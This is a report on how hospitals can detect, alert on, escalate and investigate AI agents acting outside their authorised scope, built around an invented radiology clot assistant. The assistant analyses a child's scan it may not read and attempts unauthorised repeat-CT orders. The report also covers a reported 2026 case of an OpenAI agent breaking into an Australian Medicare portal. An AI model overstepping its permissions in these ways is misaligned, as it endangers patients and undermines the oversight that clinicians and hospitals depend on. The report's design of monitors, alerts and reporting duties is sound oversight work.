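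Direct comparisons of this kind are rare. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts and found no randomised trial of a passive alert. Of the randomised trials, 62% reported better prescribing, compared with 89% of the other studies. Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria.

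Stronger interruptions change behaviour more but can delay care. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop", an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors dropped the second drug after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had waited for a drug they needed, although none came to harm. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hospital where doctors who wanted to repeat any of about 1,200 tests had to phone the laboratory. They phoned after only 3% of alerts, but the reported savings did not include the cost of the doctors' time.

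Showing fewer alerts can also help. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues switched nine Dutch intensive care units, in random order, to a system that warned only of high-risk drug combinations. After adjustment, doctors gave 12% fewer of these combinations (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). Five of the units already had interaction alerts and four did not, so the result mixes the effect of removing unimportant warnings with that of introducing important ones.

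#### Sepsis alerts and bedside alarms

Hospitals use software to monitor patients' records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested one widely used model on 227,091 hospital visits. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis, depending on the hospital. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and only 2% to 4% of the high scores were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for the same model: 14.5% when counted by patient and about 4% when counted by score, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital that sent a message for every high score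 would therefore get many more false alerts for each true one than a hospital that sent a single message per patient.

Sepsis alerts can save lives. The protocol *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a Saudi trial that notified the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and required both the nurse and a physician to acknowledge the message. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (Solomon, 2024) reports that, among the trial's 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert. The trial compared the alert with no alert, so it doesn't show how much the double acknowledgement contributed.

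Experience with bedside monitoring has been worse. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* included 48 studies of alerts. The effects were mostly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Frequent false alarms led some nurses to switch the alarms off and others to ignore them, including alarms that could have signalled real deterioration.

### Where the comparison fails

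Override rates for drug warnings are a poor guide to how staff will respond to a scope alert, because a drug warning concerns the patient and a scope alert concerns the AI's conduct. A doctor who knows the patient can be right to override a drug warning. Even if the radiologist knows that the patient needs a repeat CT, however, the assistant is still not authorised to order one. The radiologist can place the order, but only the people who set the hospital's policy can widen the assistant's permission.

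A drug warning also follows something the doctor has just done, whereas a scope alert may be the doctor's first sign that the AI could take such an action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls it "automation surprise" when a clinician discovers that an agent has acted without their direction. It counts this as a safety event even if the action was correct, because a clinician who doesn't know what an agent may do cannot supervise it reliably. A scope alert therefore has to explain more than a drug warning does.

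Another difference is that one out-of-scope action may reveal a fault that affects many patients. If the routing sent one 15-year-old's scan to the assistant, it may have sent others. The radiologist can protect the patient whose scan is open but can't search for the rest, so the alert must also reach a second person who can.

The findings on attention should apply to alerts about AI software better than the override rates do. Nothing suggests that clinicians would tolerate false alarms or repeated alerts more readily because they concern software.

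### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose the invented hospital's AI tools take 20,000 actions a month, such as opening records, saving drafts and changing the queue, and 20 of them are out of scope. A detector catches 19 of the 20 (95%) and wrongly flags a small share of the other 19,980.

| | Wrongly flags 1% | Wrongly flags 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 19 | 19 |
| False alerts | 200 | 10 |
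| Missed events | 1 | 1 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 9% | 66% |
| Alerts per day | About 7 | About 1 |

More than nine in ten of the first detector's alerts are false, even though its accuracy sounds high. Catching the one event it misses would raise the share of true alerts to only 9% (20 of 220). For 90% of its alerts to be true, the detector could raise only about two false alerts a month, or one per 9,500 permitted actions.

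A stricter threshold reduces false flags but usually misses more events. If the detector reached the 0.05% rate by catching only 70% of out-of-scope actions, it would raise 14 true alerts and 10 false ones a month, so 58% of alerts would be correct. It would also miss six events a month instead of one.

Fixed rules avoid most of this problem. An order request from the assistant's account is almost certainly out of scope, because the permission table forbids all orders from that account. The rule gives a false alert only if someone wrote it wrongly or failed to update it. A statistical test for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening more records than normal, will have a false-flag rate that the hospital can learn only by measuring it. It is reasonable to let a fixed rule trigger an interruption, and to have a person check a statistical flag first. At three minutes a flag, checking the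 first detector's 219 flags would take about 11 hours a month.

The hospital should count events instead of messages. If the assistant retried each refused action four times, the second detector would send 95 true messages and 10 false ones. The share of true messages would rise to 90%, but staff would learn of the same 19 events while receiving more than three times as many messages. Each event should produce one alert, with a running count of the retries.

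### Which events merit an interruption

An alert should interrupt a clinician only when an out-of-scope action has had an effect, or is about to, and the clinician can do something now to protect a patient. If the gateway has already blocked the action, interrupting the clinician would distract them without preventing anything.

*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* likewise proposes, based on interviews, that interruption should be in proportion to how critical the problem is. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on electrical medical equipment, similarly sets an alarm's priority by how severe the harm could be if nobody responds and how quickly it could develop. The standard is for equipment such as patient monitors and ventilators, so it doesn't determine how a hospital should report an agent's conduct. But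 the severity and speed of potential harm are useful for ranking scope alerts, along with whether the action took effect.

| Tier | What has happened | Example | How staff learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | The action took effect and could harm a patient within hours | An unapproved message tells a ward doctor to start blood thinners | Phone call and on-screen interruption |
| Prompt | An out-of-scope result has reached a clinician who may rely on it | A radiologist has opened the AI result for a 15-year-old | On-screen interruption |
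| Routine | The gateway blocked the action, or nobody has yet confirmed a statistical flag | The assistant's refused order | Passive line on the screen, and a daily list |
| Count only | An input rule worked as intended | The age rule held back a child's scan | Weekly total |

Walsh's trial suggests that few clinicians will act on a passive line. This is acceptable in the routine tier because no patient depends on clinicians acting on it. Alerts that need an answer should not be placed in that tier. If an unconfirmed flag concerns an action that could cause serious harm, the gateway should hold the action until someone has checked it.

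Repeated refusals should move an event up a tier. Three refused orders in an hour may mean that an update has changed the assistant's behaviour. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends a circuit breaker, which automatically pauses the agent and alerts a supervisor when the agent behaves abnormally. The hospital would have to choose the limit that triggers it.

The evidence for tiered alerts is only modest. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, studies at single hospitals have shown that tiered drug alerts are feasible. But clinicians override the most severe interaction warnings at a high rate, which shows how tiers can fail. The top tier has to stay small, or clinicians will learn to dismiss its alerts along with the rest.

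### Choosing the recipient

Xu and colleagues want every automated safeguard to have a defined trigger, response, owner and log entry. The owner matters because if several people receive an alert, each may assume that another will deal with it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney disease, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts. A common theme in their comments was that another physician should decide.

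The invented hospital has four possible recipients:

- **The reading clinician** owns any alert about a scan that they are reading or have signed, because they can disregard the AI result or correct the report.
- **The treating clinician** owns an alert if they have received an out-of-scope message or may be about to act on one. Otherwise they hear about the event from the radiologist, and only if it affects treatment.
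- **The AI safety lead**, the person the hospital has made responsible for how its AI tools behave, receives every event and looks for others like it. Most arrive in the daily list.
- **IT staff** own the technical task, such as suspending the assistant's account or correcting the routing. At night the on-call engineer needs the authority to suspend the account without waiting for the AI safety lead.

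When an event needs both clinical and technical action, the hospital should send separate alerts to the radiologist and the engineer, because neither can do the other's task. For example, the radiologist may need to decide whether a report is safe while the engineer repairs the routing.

The software also has to send the alert to the right person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists a prompt that was meant for doctors admitting a patient to hospital but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record. A scope alert could likewise reach the wrong person if it went to whoever last opened the scan, who might be a student or a surgeon preparing for an operation.

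### Choosing the moment

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it for another purpose. An alert about the scan on the screen fits the radiologist's task, but one about a different patient's scan from that morning interrupts it. Unless it is urgent, an alert about an earlier scan should wait until the radiologist closes the current one.

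Some settings call for less intrusive alerts. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a Californian hospital that put a coloured message at the side of the screen in its operating rooms because staff feared that a pop-up might appear during an emergency. An alert could similarly distract a radiologist guiding a needle with live images, so even an urgent one should go to a colleague outside the room.

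If the software finds the problem before anyone has seen the AI result, it can hide the result and show that the scan has no AI result. Timing then doesn't matter, because the radiologist has no false information to disregard.

### The two alerts

If the input checks work, the 15-year-old's scan never reaches the assistant and no alert is needed. Suppose instead that a clerk mistyped the year of birth, the technologist chose the wrong preset, and the image check did not detect the missing contrast. The assistant analyses the scan at 10:42. The radiologist records a first answer and opens the AI result at 10:58. At 11:05, before the radiologist has signed, a clerk corrects the date of birth and the software identifies the patient as 15.

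The second alert concerns the order that the gateway refused at 14:15. The patients' details are invented.

| | The 15-year-old's scan | The attempted order |
|---|---|---|
| Tier and recipient | Prompt; interrupts the reading radiologist | Routine; passive line for the reading radiologist, entry in the AI safety lead's list |
| Heading | "Disregard the AI result for this scan" | "AI order refused: no repeat CT ordered" |
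| What the AI did | "The clot assistant analysed this scan at 10:42. It may read adult scans only, and the patient is 15." | "The clot assistant tried to order a repeat CT at 14:15. It may not order scans." |
| Whether it took effect | "You opened its result at 10:58. Nothing has gone to the referring doctor." | "No. The system created no order and sent the patient no message." |
| Which patient | "Patient A, age 15, hospital number ending 4471, chest CT" | "Patient B, age 62, hospital number ending 8026, CT of the lung arteries" |
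| What to do now | "Read the scan again without the AI result before you sign." | "Nothing, unless you think the patient needs another CT. If so, order it yourself." |
| Permitted responses | "I will read it again" / "Ask a colleague to read it" / "This alert is wrong" | None needed; optional "Open order form" or "This alert is wrong" |

The heading contains the instruction or the outcome, in case the radiologist reads nothing else. "Scope violation: rule 3.2" would be accurate, but the radiologist would have to work out whether the patient is at risk. "AI error" would be misleading in the first case, because the result might be correct.

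The alert should have a separate line for whether the action took effect. A radiologist told only that the AI attempted an order might phone the booking office to cancel an order that doesn't exist.

Neither alert has an "Allow" button, since the radiologist isn't authorised to extend the assistant's scope. The first alert offers a colleague's reading because the radiologist has already seen the AI result and may find it hard to disregard. The "This alert is wrong" option helps the AI safety lead find faulty rules, and is also the right choice if the clerk's correction was a mistake. There is no general "Dismiss" button because it would leave no record of whether the radiologist had agreed, disagreed or failed to read the message.

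The response options should also allow for sensible actions that aren't on the screen. In the blood pressure study, clinicians most often overrode the alert because they planned to measure the pressure again, which is still a way of acting on it.

The reading software could block signing until the radiologist answers the first alert. This hard stop would be milder than the one in the warfarin trial, because it would require one click and would not block treatment. The radiologist could still phone the referring doctor about an urgent finding. A hard stop would serve no purpose for the attempted order, because the gateway has already stopped the assistant.

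### When nobody answers

An unanswered alert may mean that the radiologist has gone home, is with a patient or has turned off the sound. The hospital has to decide in advance who comes next. For an unapproved message about blood thinners, the sequence might be:

1. **At once.** The gateway suspends the assistant's right to send messages. The treating doctor gets a phone call and an on-screen alert, and the AI safety lead gets a copy.
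2. **After 5 minutes.** The alert goes to the senior doctor on call for the same ward.
3. **After 10 minutes.** The hospital's duty manager phones the ward and asks a nurse to hold the drug until a doctor has checked the order.

The times are invented, and a hospital should base its own on how quickly staff could give the drug. The AI safety lead is not responsible for this alert because the immediate task is clinical. If the doctor acknowledges the alert by pressing "I will deal with it", the escalation should pause for ten minutes, then resume if the doctor has not recorded a decision.

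The interval can be longer for a prompt alert. If the radiologist leaves the 15-year-old's scan unsigned and doesn't answer the alert within half an hour, the scan can return to the queue without its AI result for another radiologist to read. The assistant must never regain a suspended right just because time has passed.

Each escalation step interrupts another person, so a false alert disrupts more work the further it escalates. This is another reason to restrict the urgent tier to events confirmed by a fixed rule or by a person.

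### Testing with simulated events

Under IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, manufacturers identify the tasks in which a user's mistake could cause harm, test designs with users during development, and then test the finished interface. A hospital that writes its own alerts can follow the same sequence on a smaller scale.

The alert can begin with a silent run, like the one suggested earlier for the gateway. Walsh's team ran their suicide-risk model silently before the trial. A silent run shows how many alerts staff would have received, but not how they would respond.

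To check whether radiologists understand the alert, researchers can have them work through a list of old scans in a test system, where a few scans trigger scope alerts. The researchers should not say which ones. Afterwards, each radiologist explains what the AI did, whether its action took effect and what they decided to do. A radiologist who clicked the right button but wrongly believed that a repeat CT was already booked has misunderstood the alert.

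Small tests can find a confusing phrase but can't prove that an alert is safe. Even if the true failure rate were 18%, all 15 radiologists in a test would respond correctly about one time in 20.

The hospital also has to test the people and systems around the alert. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends at least one tabletop exercise, in which staff activate the pause mechanism and carry out the fallback procedure. This can reveal that a pause doesn't reach every part of the system, or that the fallback depends on a role nobody fills at weekends. An exercise outside office hours is more informative because it tests the fallback when fewer staff are available.

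Drills using a fictitious patient should continue after launch, because real urgent alerts may be months apart. The record must make clear to the laboratory, pharmacy and booking office that the patient is fictitious, so that nobody prepares a drug or gives away a scanning slot. Too many drills would become false alarms. One drill per department every few months seems a sensible start, although no trial has established the right frequency.

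### Measuring whether the alert works

In the interviews with hospital staff mentioned earlier, administrators and clinicians judged alerts by different standards. Administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to safety events. The clinicians who received it wanted it to change care, improve outcomes and be accepted most of the time. An alert could therefore meet the administrators' standard even if every radiologist closed it without reading it.

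The most useful measure is the time from when the out-of-scope action takes effect to when someone takes the correct action. If the assistant's message reaches the ward at 14:00, the alert appears at 14:20 and a doctor stops the treatment at 14:26, the patient is at risk for 26 minutes. Detection takes 20 of those minutes, and rewording the alert would not reduce them.

Clicking a response to an alert should not count as taking the correct action. In Walsh's trial, clinicians who saw the pop-up chose to assess the patient in 121 visits but documented an assessment in only 63 of these. The hospital can instead check whether the radiologist recorded a new answer after the alert about the 15-year-old's scan, and whether the drug order changed after the message about blood thinners.

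The median response time can hide the slow response that matters most. If staff answer nine drills within three minutes and the tenth after 50 minutes, the median is still three minutes or less. With so few events, the AI safety lead should review every slow case to find out who was on duty, what the alert looked like and whether the escalation worked.

The hospital also has to weigh speed against the burden on staff. It should track how many interruptions each clinician receives per shift, how many alerts were right, and how many out-of-scope actions were found only through a complaint or a later log review. If radiologists mark more than half of one type of alert as wrong, and reviewers agree, the AI safety lead should correct the rule that triggers it or stop those alerts from interrupting anyone until the rule is fixed.

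## Responding to an out-of-scope action

Once someone has answered the alert, the hospital needs an agreed procedure to follow. The procedure below is for the invented hospital. Steps 1 and 2 start at the same time because different people carry them out.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protect the patient | Disregard the AI result; hold any test or treatment that came from it | Reading radiologist or treating clinician |
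| 2. Stop or restrict the AI | Suspend the function at fault | On-call IT engineer |
| 3. Reverse what it did | Cancel orders, withdraw messages, correct the record | Treating clinician decides, IT staff assist |
| 4. Find other affected patients | Search the logs and the scan records | AI safety lead |
| 5. Read their scans again | Read without the AI result or the old report | A radiologist who did not sign the original |
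| 6. Tell those concerned | Patients, referring doctors, staff and the vendor | Treating clinician tells patients; AI safety lead tells the others |
| 7. Report | Internal safety report, then any outside report | Patient safety office |
| 8. Find the cause | Test the software, the data and the routing separately | AI safety lead, IT staff and vendor |
| 9. Decide on restart | Check the results against criteria set in advance | AI governance committee |

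The committee makes the final decision because the people who run a tool may be too keen to return it to use. *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), recommends that the team overseeing a tool share no members with the team that deploys it, if possible.

IT staff should copy the logs before they change anything, since a correction can overwrite the evidence. A clinician has to approve each reversal in step 3, because the patient may still need an order that the AI had no authority to place.

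### Stopping the assistant and reading without it

The engineer should suspend the smallest part of the system that is sure to contain the fault. When the assistant analyses the 15-year-old's scan, the input checks have failed and nobody knows how many other scans they have let through, so the engineer stops all new scans from reaching the assistant. After the refused order, the assistant can keep running because the gateway is still blocking its requests.

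Stopping the assistant can also delay urgent reports. The invented hospital sees about two clots a day. If its queue resembled the one in the queueing model, a one-day pause would delay the report on each clot by roughly half an hour.

Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to write the plan for working without a tool before they deploy it. For the clot assistant, it might contain four rules:

- The reading screen shows "AI off: no scan assessed for clots since 11:10", so that nobody takes a missing mark as reassurance.
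- A coordinator moves lung-artery scans from the emergency department and the wards ahead of routine work, oldest first.
- If one of these scans is still unread after 30 minutes, the coordinator phones a second radiologist.
- At night, a senior radiologist checks a resident's reading before the patient goes home.

This fallback is manageable because radiologists at the hospital already read every lung-artery scan. It would be harder for a breast screening programme that had adopted the Swedish arrangement, because its reading work would nearly double and it would need reserve readers or fewer appointments.

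### How far back to search

The search for other cases should cover the period from the last date the failed safeguard was known to work until the repaired one passes its test. Starting from the first known case could miss earlier cases that went unnoticed.

The 15-year-old's scan reached the assistant because of three separate failures, and each needs its own search.

| What failed | How to search | How far back |
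|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Compare each patient's current date of birth with the scan date | To the day the hospital switched the assistant on |
| Choice of preset | Compare the scan the doctor ordered with the preset used | To the day the hospital switched the assistant on |
| Contrast check | Run the repaired check on every scan the assistant analysed | To the check's last successful test |

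The first two searches cover the whole period because no test has shown that the dates and presets were right, and a database query takes little time. If the hospital had never tested the contrast check, that search would have to cover the whole period too.

Suppose the hospital switched the assistant on two years ago and it has analysed 400 scans a month, or 9,600 in all. The contrast check last passed a test three months and 1,200 scans ago. The age search finds six patients under 18, and the contrast search finds 21 unsuitable scans. Two patients, including the 15-year-old, are on both lists, and the preset search adds nobody. That makes 25 patients, 24 of them new.

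These searches can miss cases. A wrong date of birth that nobody has corrected will still look right, and the repaired check may have its own faults. A technologist should therefore inspect a random sample of the scans that passed. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. This follows from a standard rule for samples with no failures, in which three divided by the sample size gives the upper 95% limit. Even then, about a dozen of the 1,200 could be unsuitable.

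A radiologist should reread all 24 scans, including those the AI left unmarked, because a missing mark may have influenced the original report. This takes just under four hours. In the example, 23 reports need no correction. The other had ruled out a clot, but the contrast in the scan was too faint to show one. The radiologist corrects the report and phones the treating doctor the same day. The doctor examines the patient and finds no sign of a clot.

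#### Other attempts to order scans

The gateway blocked the order at 14:15, so the patient needs no protection. But the assistant may have had a scan booked another way, so the AI safety lead searches all of its order requests and messages since it went live, including those the gateway allowed.

Suppose the search finds three refused orders, all since the hospital installed version 4.2 two weeks earlier. It also finds a message asking a referring doctor to "please book a repeat CT". A radiologist had approved the message, and the doctor had booked the scan for the following week. A search of refused requests alone would have missed this booking. The treating doctor now decides that the patient doesn't need the scan, cancels it and explains why to the patient.

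### Telling patients and classifying the event

The hospital should tell any patient whose care changed, or should have changed, because of the AI. In the example, these are the patient with the corrected report and the patient with the cancelled scan. The case for telling the 15-year-old's family is weaker because the radiologist reread the scan before signing, but a short explanation would still be sensible. Joyce and colleagues point out that clinical AI is often largely invisible to patients, so the family would be unlikely to find out otherwise.

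Duke's health system adds an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports instead of running a separate system. When a report has the flag, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the usual investigation, along with the tool's clinical and technical owners. The reviewer records the severity, cause, remedy and potential for harm, even when no harm occurred. Duke keeps other concerns, such as screens that are hard to use, in a separate file.

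The Duke paper gives harm, mitigated harm and near miss as examples of severity categories. It doesn't define them in detail, but the invented hospital might use them like this:

| Event | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 15-year-old's scan | Near miss | The radiologist disregarded the result before signing |
| The report that wrongly ruled out a clot | Near miss | The patient went without a proper answer but came to no harm |
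| The refused order | Near miss | The gateway stopped it |
| The repeat CT, if it had gone ahead | Harm | Unnecessary radiation, and perhaps contrast dye |

Duke's dashboards count events by severity, AI product and location. A hospital that wants to track out-of-scope actions should also record whether the AI was authorised to do what it did. Otherwise, a clot missed on a permitted scan may be counted together with the analysis of a child's scan by an AI authorised only for adults.

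The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance together in 2025. According to Joyce and colleagues, it describes AI safety events as systemic errors involving unsafe recommendations, failing performance or near misses. The refused order would therefore qualify. The guidance is voluntary and encourages hospitals to report such events confidentially to independent bodies, such as patient safety organisations.

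### Reporting duties

The law places most reporting duties on the manufacturer. The reporting periods below start on the day the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the event, so the AI safety lead should record that time.

| | Hospital | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA within 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases |
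| European Union | National law decides | Serious incidents to the national authority within 15 days; 10 for a death or unexpected serious deterioration; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Great Britain | Device problems through the regulator's reporting schemes, such as Yellow Card | The same periods as in the EU, to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency |

In the United States, Part 803 of the FDA's regulations covers events that a device may have caused or contributed to, including through user error. A hospital may therefore have to report a death that followed its own routing mistake. It doesn't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, but can do so voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme. A manufacturer must report a malfunction if a recurrence would likely cause death or serious injury.

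The EU's medical device regulation also covers near misses that might have led to serious harm. The AI Act requires hospitals to inform the manufacturer and the authorities of a serious incident, but for medical devices this duty has been postponed to August 2028. In England, hospitals also record safety events in a national NHS service, and a legal duty of candour requires them to tell patients about incidents above a set level of harm.

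A US hospital would not clearly have to report any of the invented hospital's events, because nobody died or was seriously injured. It should still tell the manufacturer about the attempted orders, since other hospitals may have installed the same version. An EU or British manufacturer would have to judge whether a missed clot on an unsuitable scan might have caused serious harm.

An agent that only schedules appointments may not be a medical device, which would put it outside these rules. If it opens the wrong patient's record, privacy law may apply instead. Under EU and UK data protection law, the hospital has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US health privacy rules give the hospital up to 60 days to notify the affected patients.

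#### Late notice in the Medicare portal case

A recent Australian case, from health administration rather than clinical care, shows how long notification can take. On 18 June 2026 US time (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the sequence of events, based on emails and texts tabled in parliament.

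| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieved public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |

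OpenAI had sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government's systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why.

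The company took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, and at least another 29 to tell the government. A hospital could shorten the delay in notification by contract, for example by requiring a vendor to phone a named person within 24 hours of discovering an out-of-scope action. The hospital would also have to make sure that someone answers the phone. A notification deadline would not help the vendor detect the action sooner.

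The Australian government ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* included reporting thresholds, escalation and AI firms' duties to give notice. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that immediate reporting would become mandatory for AI companies, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only asks the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting.

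The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had not released the full review. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting.

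### Separating a failing model from faulty data or routing

The repair depends on where the fault is. Retraining a model won't help if the hospital is sending it the wrong scans. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring that triggers an investigation when a measure crosses a threshold, to determine whether the algorithm has deteriorated or the problem is in the data or the connections between systems.

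Their monitoring uses two kinds of measure that don't need an immediate diagnosis for every scan: whether the software's inputs and outputs stay stable over time, and how far its predictions have moved from those it made when the hospital first deployed it. They also use the model's uncertainty to choose which scans to review first.

An illustrative graph in their paper tracks scans from one scanner. After a software update in week 6, the monitored measure crosses its threshold in week 7. Staff investigate, pause the triage algorithm and correct the step that prepares images for it. They retest the algorithm and switch it back on, and the measure returns to normal in week 10.

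The graph uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Suppose *p* is the share of baseline scans in each category, *q* is this week's share, and *m* is the average of the two. Then:

divergence = ½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The clot assistant normally flags about 18% of scans. The hospital does about 92 of these scans a week, so chance alone would usually keep the weekly share between 10% and 26%. A week at 30% would be unusual, but the divergence would be only 0.014. The threshold should therefore be based on the hospital's own week-to-week variation.

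Divergence can be high because more patients had clots that week, even if the model is working properly. It can also stay low while accuracy falls, because software that misses five more clots and raises five more false flags still flags the same number of scans.

A few tests can narrow down the cause:

| Test | Result | Likely location of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run old scans with known answers directly through the software | The answers have changed | The model or its settings |
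| Send the same scans through the normal routing | They pass the direct test but fail here | Routing or image preparation |
| Compare results by scanner | Only one scanner is affected | That scanner or its settings |
| Check recent scans against independent diagnoses | Old scans pass but recent ones fail | A change in patients or images |

In the example, the model gives the same answers on the old scans as before, so it has not changed. The contrast check fails only on images from one scanner. An update to that scanner three months ago changed the brightness of its images, and the check began to mistake ordinary contrast for timed contrast. The vendor traces the attempted orders to a follow-up function that version 4.2 switched on by default.

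#### Monitoring accuracy

Stable outputs are useful early evidence, but accuracy can only be measured against diagnoses. The blind second readings that the hospital uses to audit reliance can provide some of these. If, optimistically, all 60 of the month's clots had an independent diagnosis, software with 90% sensitivity would miss six on average. It would miss 11 or more in only about one month in 30, so 11 misses is a reasonable trigger for an investigation.

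That trigger would often be slow. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the software would miss 12 clots in an average month, but in about a third of months it would miss ten or fewer. Detection would take longer if the hospital used a sample of second readings instead of complete diagnoses. The hospital also needs the quicker measures, even though they provide less information about accuracy.

### Deciding on restart

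The committee should set its criteria before the first pause. Otherwise it will be choosing them while radiologists are asking for the tool back. For the invented hospital they might be:

1. The AI safety lead has found the cause, or a tested barrier prevents the action whatever its cause.
2. The repaired safeguard stops every one of 300 unsuitable test cases.
3. It lets through at least 99% of suitable ones.
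4. The software gives the expected answers on old scans with known diagnoses.
5. A radiologist has reread the scans of every affected patient found so far.
6. A named person will check the logs daily for the first month.

Passing all 300 test cases means the true failure rate is probably below 1%. The test cases need to include scans from every scanner, or the hospital could repeat the mistake that let the contrast check fail.

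The assistant then returns to use in stages. It first runs silently for a week while the AI safety lead looks for unsuitable scans that got through. If the lead finds none, the committee restores the marks and the queue order together. The hospital also starts testing the contrast check after every scanner update and closes the case of the 15-year-old's scan.

The attempted orders need a smaller response. The vendor disables the follow-up function, and the hospital adds a rule that holds any message asking for a test. IT staff send the gateway 20 simulated orders and 20 differently worded messages asking for tests, and it stops them all. After a month without another attempt, the committee closes the event. The assistant could have stayed in use even if the vendor had never found the cause, because the gateway blocks orders regardless of why the software sends them.

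The committee should permanently withdraw a paused function if the hospital can neither find the cause of the out-of-scope action nor block it, and the action could seriously harm a patient.

### What under-reporting would hide

It is unclear whether an imaging agent has ever acted outside its authorised scope in a hospital. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents had not yet entered radiology practice, so until recently there was little opportunity for this to happen. But a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that none had occurred.

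Joyce and colleagues give several reasons why AI safety events go unreported. Staff may not know that a tool uses AI, or may attribute its error to something else. Patients seldom know that AI was involved. Frequent updates can change the risks, and an error the software makes consistently may not stand out as an error.

Out-of-scope actions can go unreported because the ones that succeed can look like ordinary care. If a doctor books a repeat CT after reading an AI-drafted message, the hospital's records show a doctor's order. If the scan is normal, nobody has a reason to file a report. Public databases would then contain mostly events that caused visible harm, and few of the near misses that could have revealed the fault earlier.

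Under-reporting also hides faults that hospitals share. Suppose 50 hospitals install the same faulty version and each has two out-of-scope orders a year. If staff report one in 20, the vendor receives five reports from 100 events, perhaps from five hospitals that each think their case is isolated. Joyce and colleagues point to a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which automatically collects outcome data on certain AI tools from participating hospitals. Such a registry can reveal a shared drop in performance sooner than one hospital could. To reveal unauthorised orders, it would also have to collect the gateways' logs.
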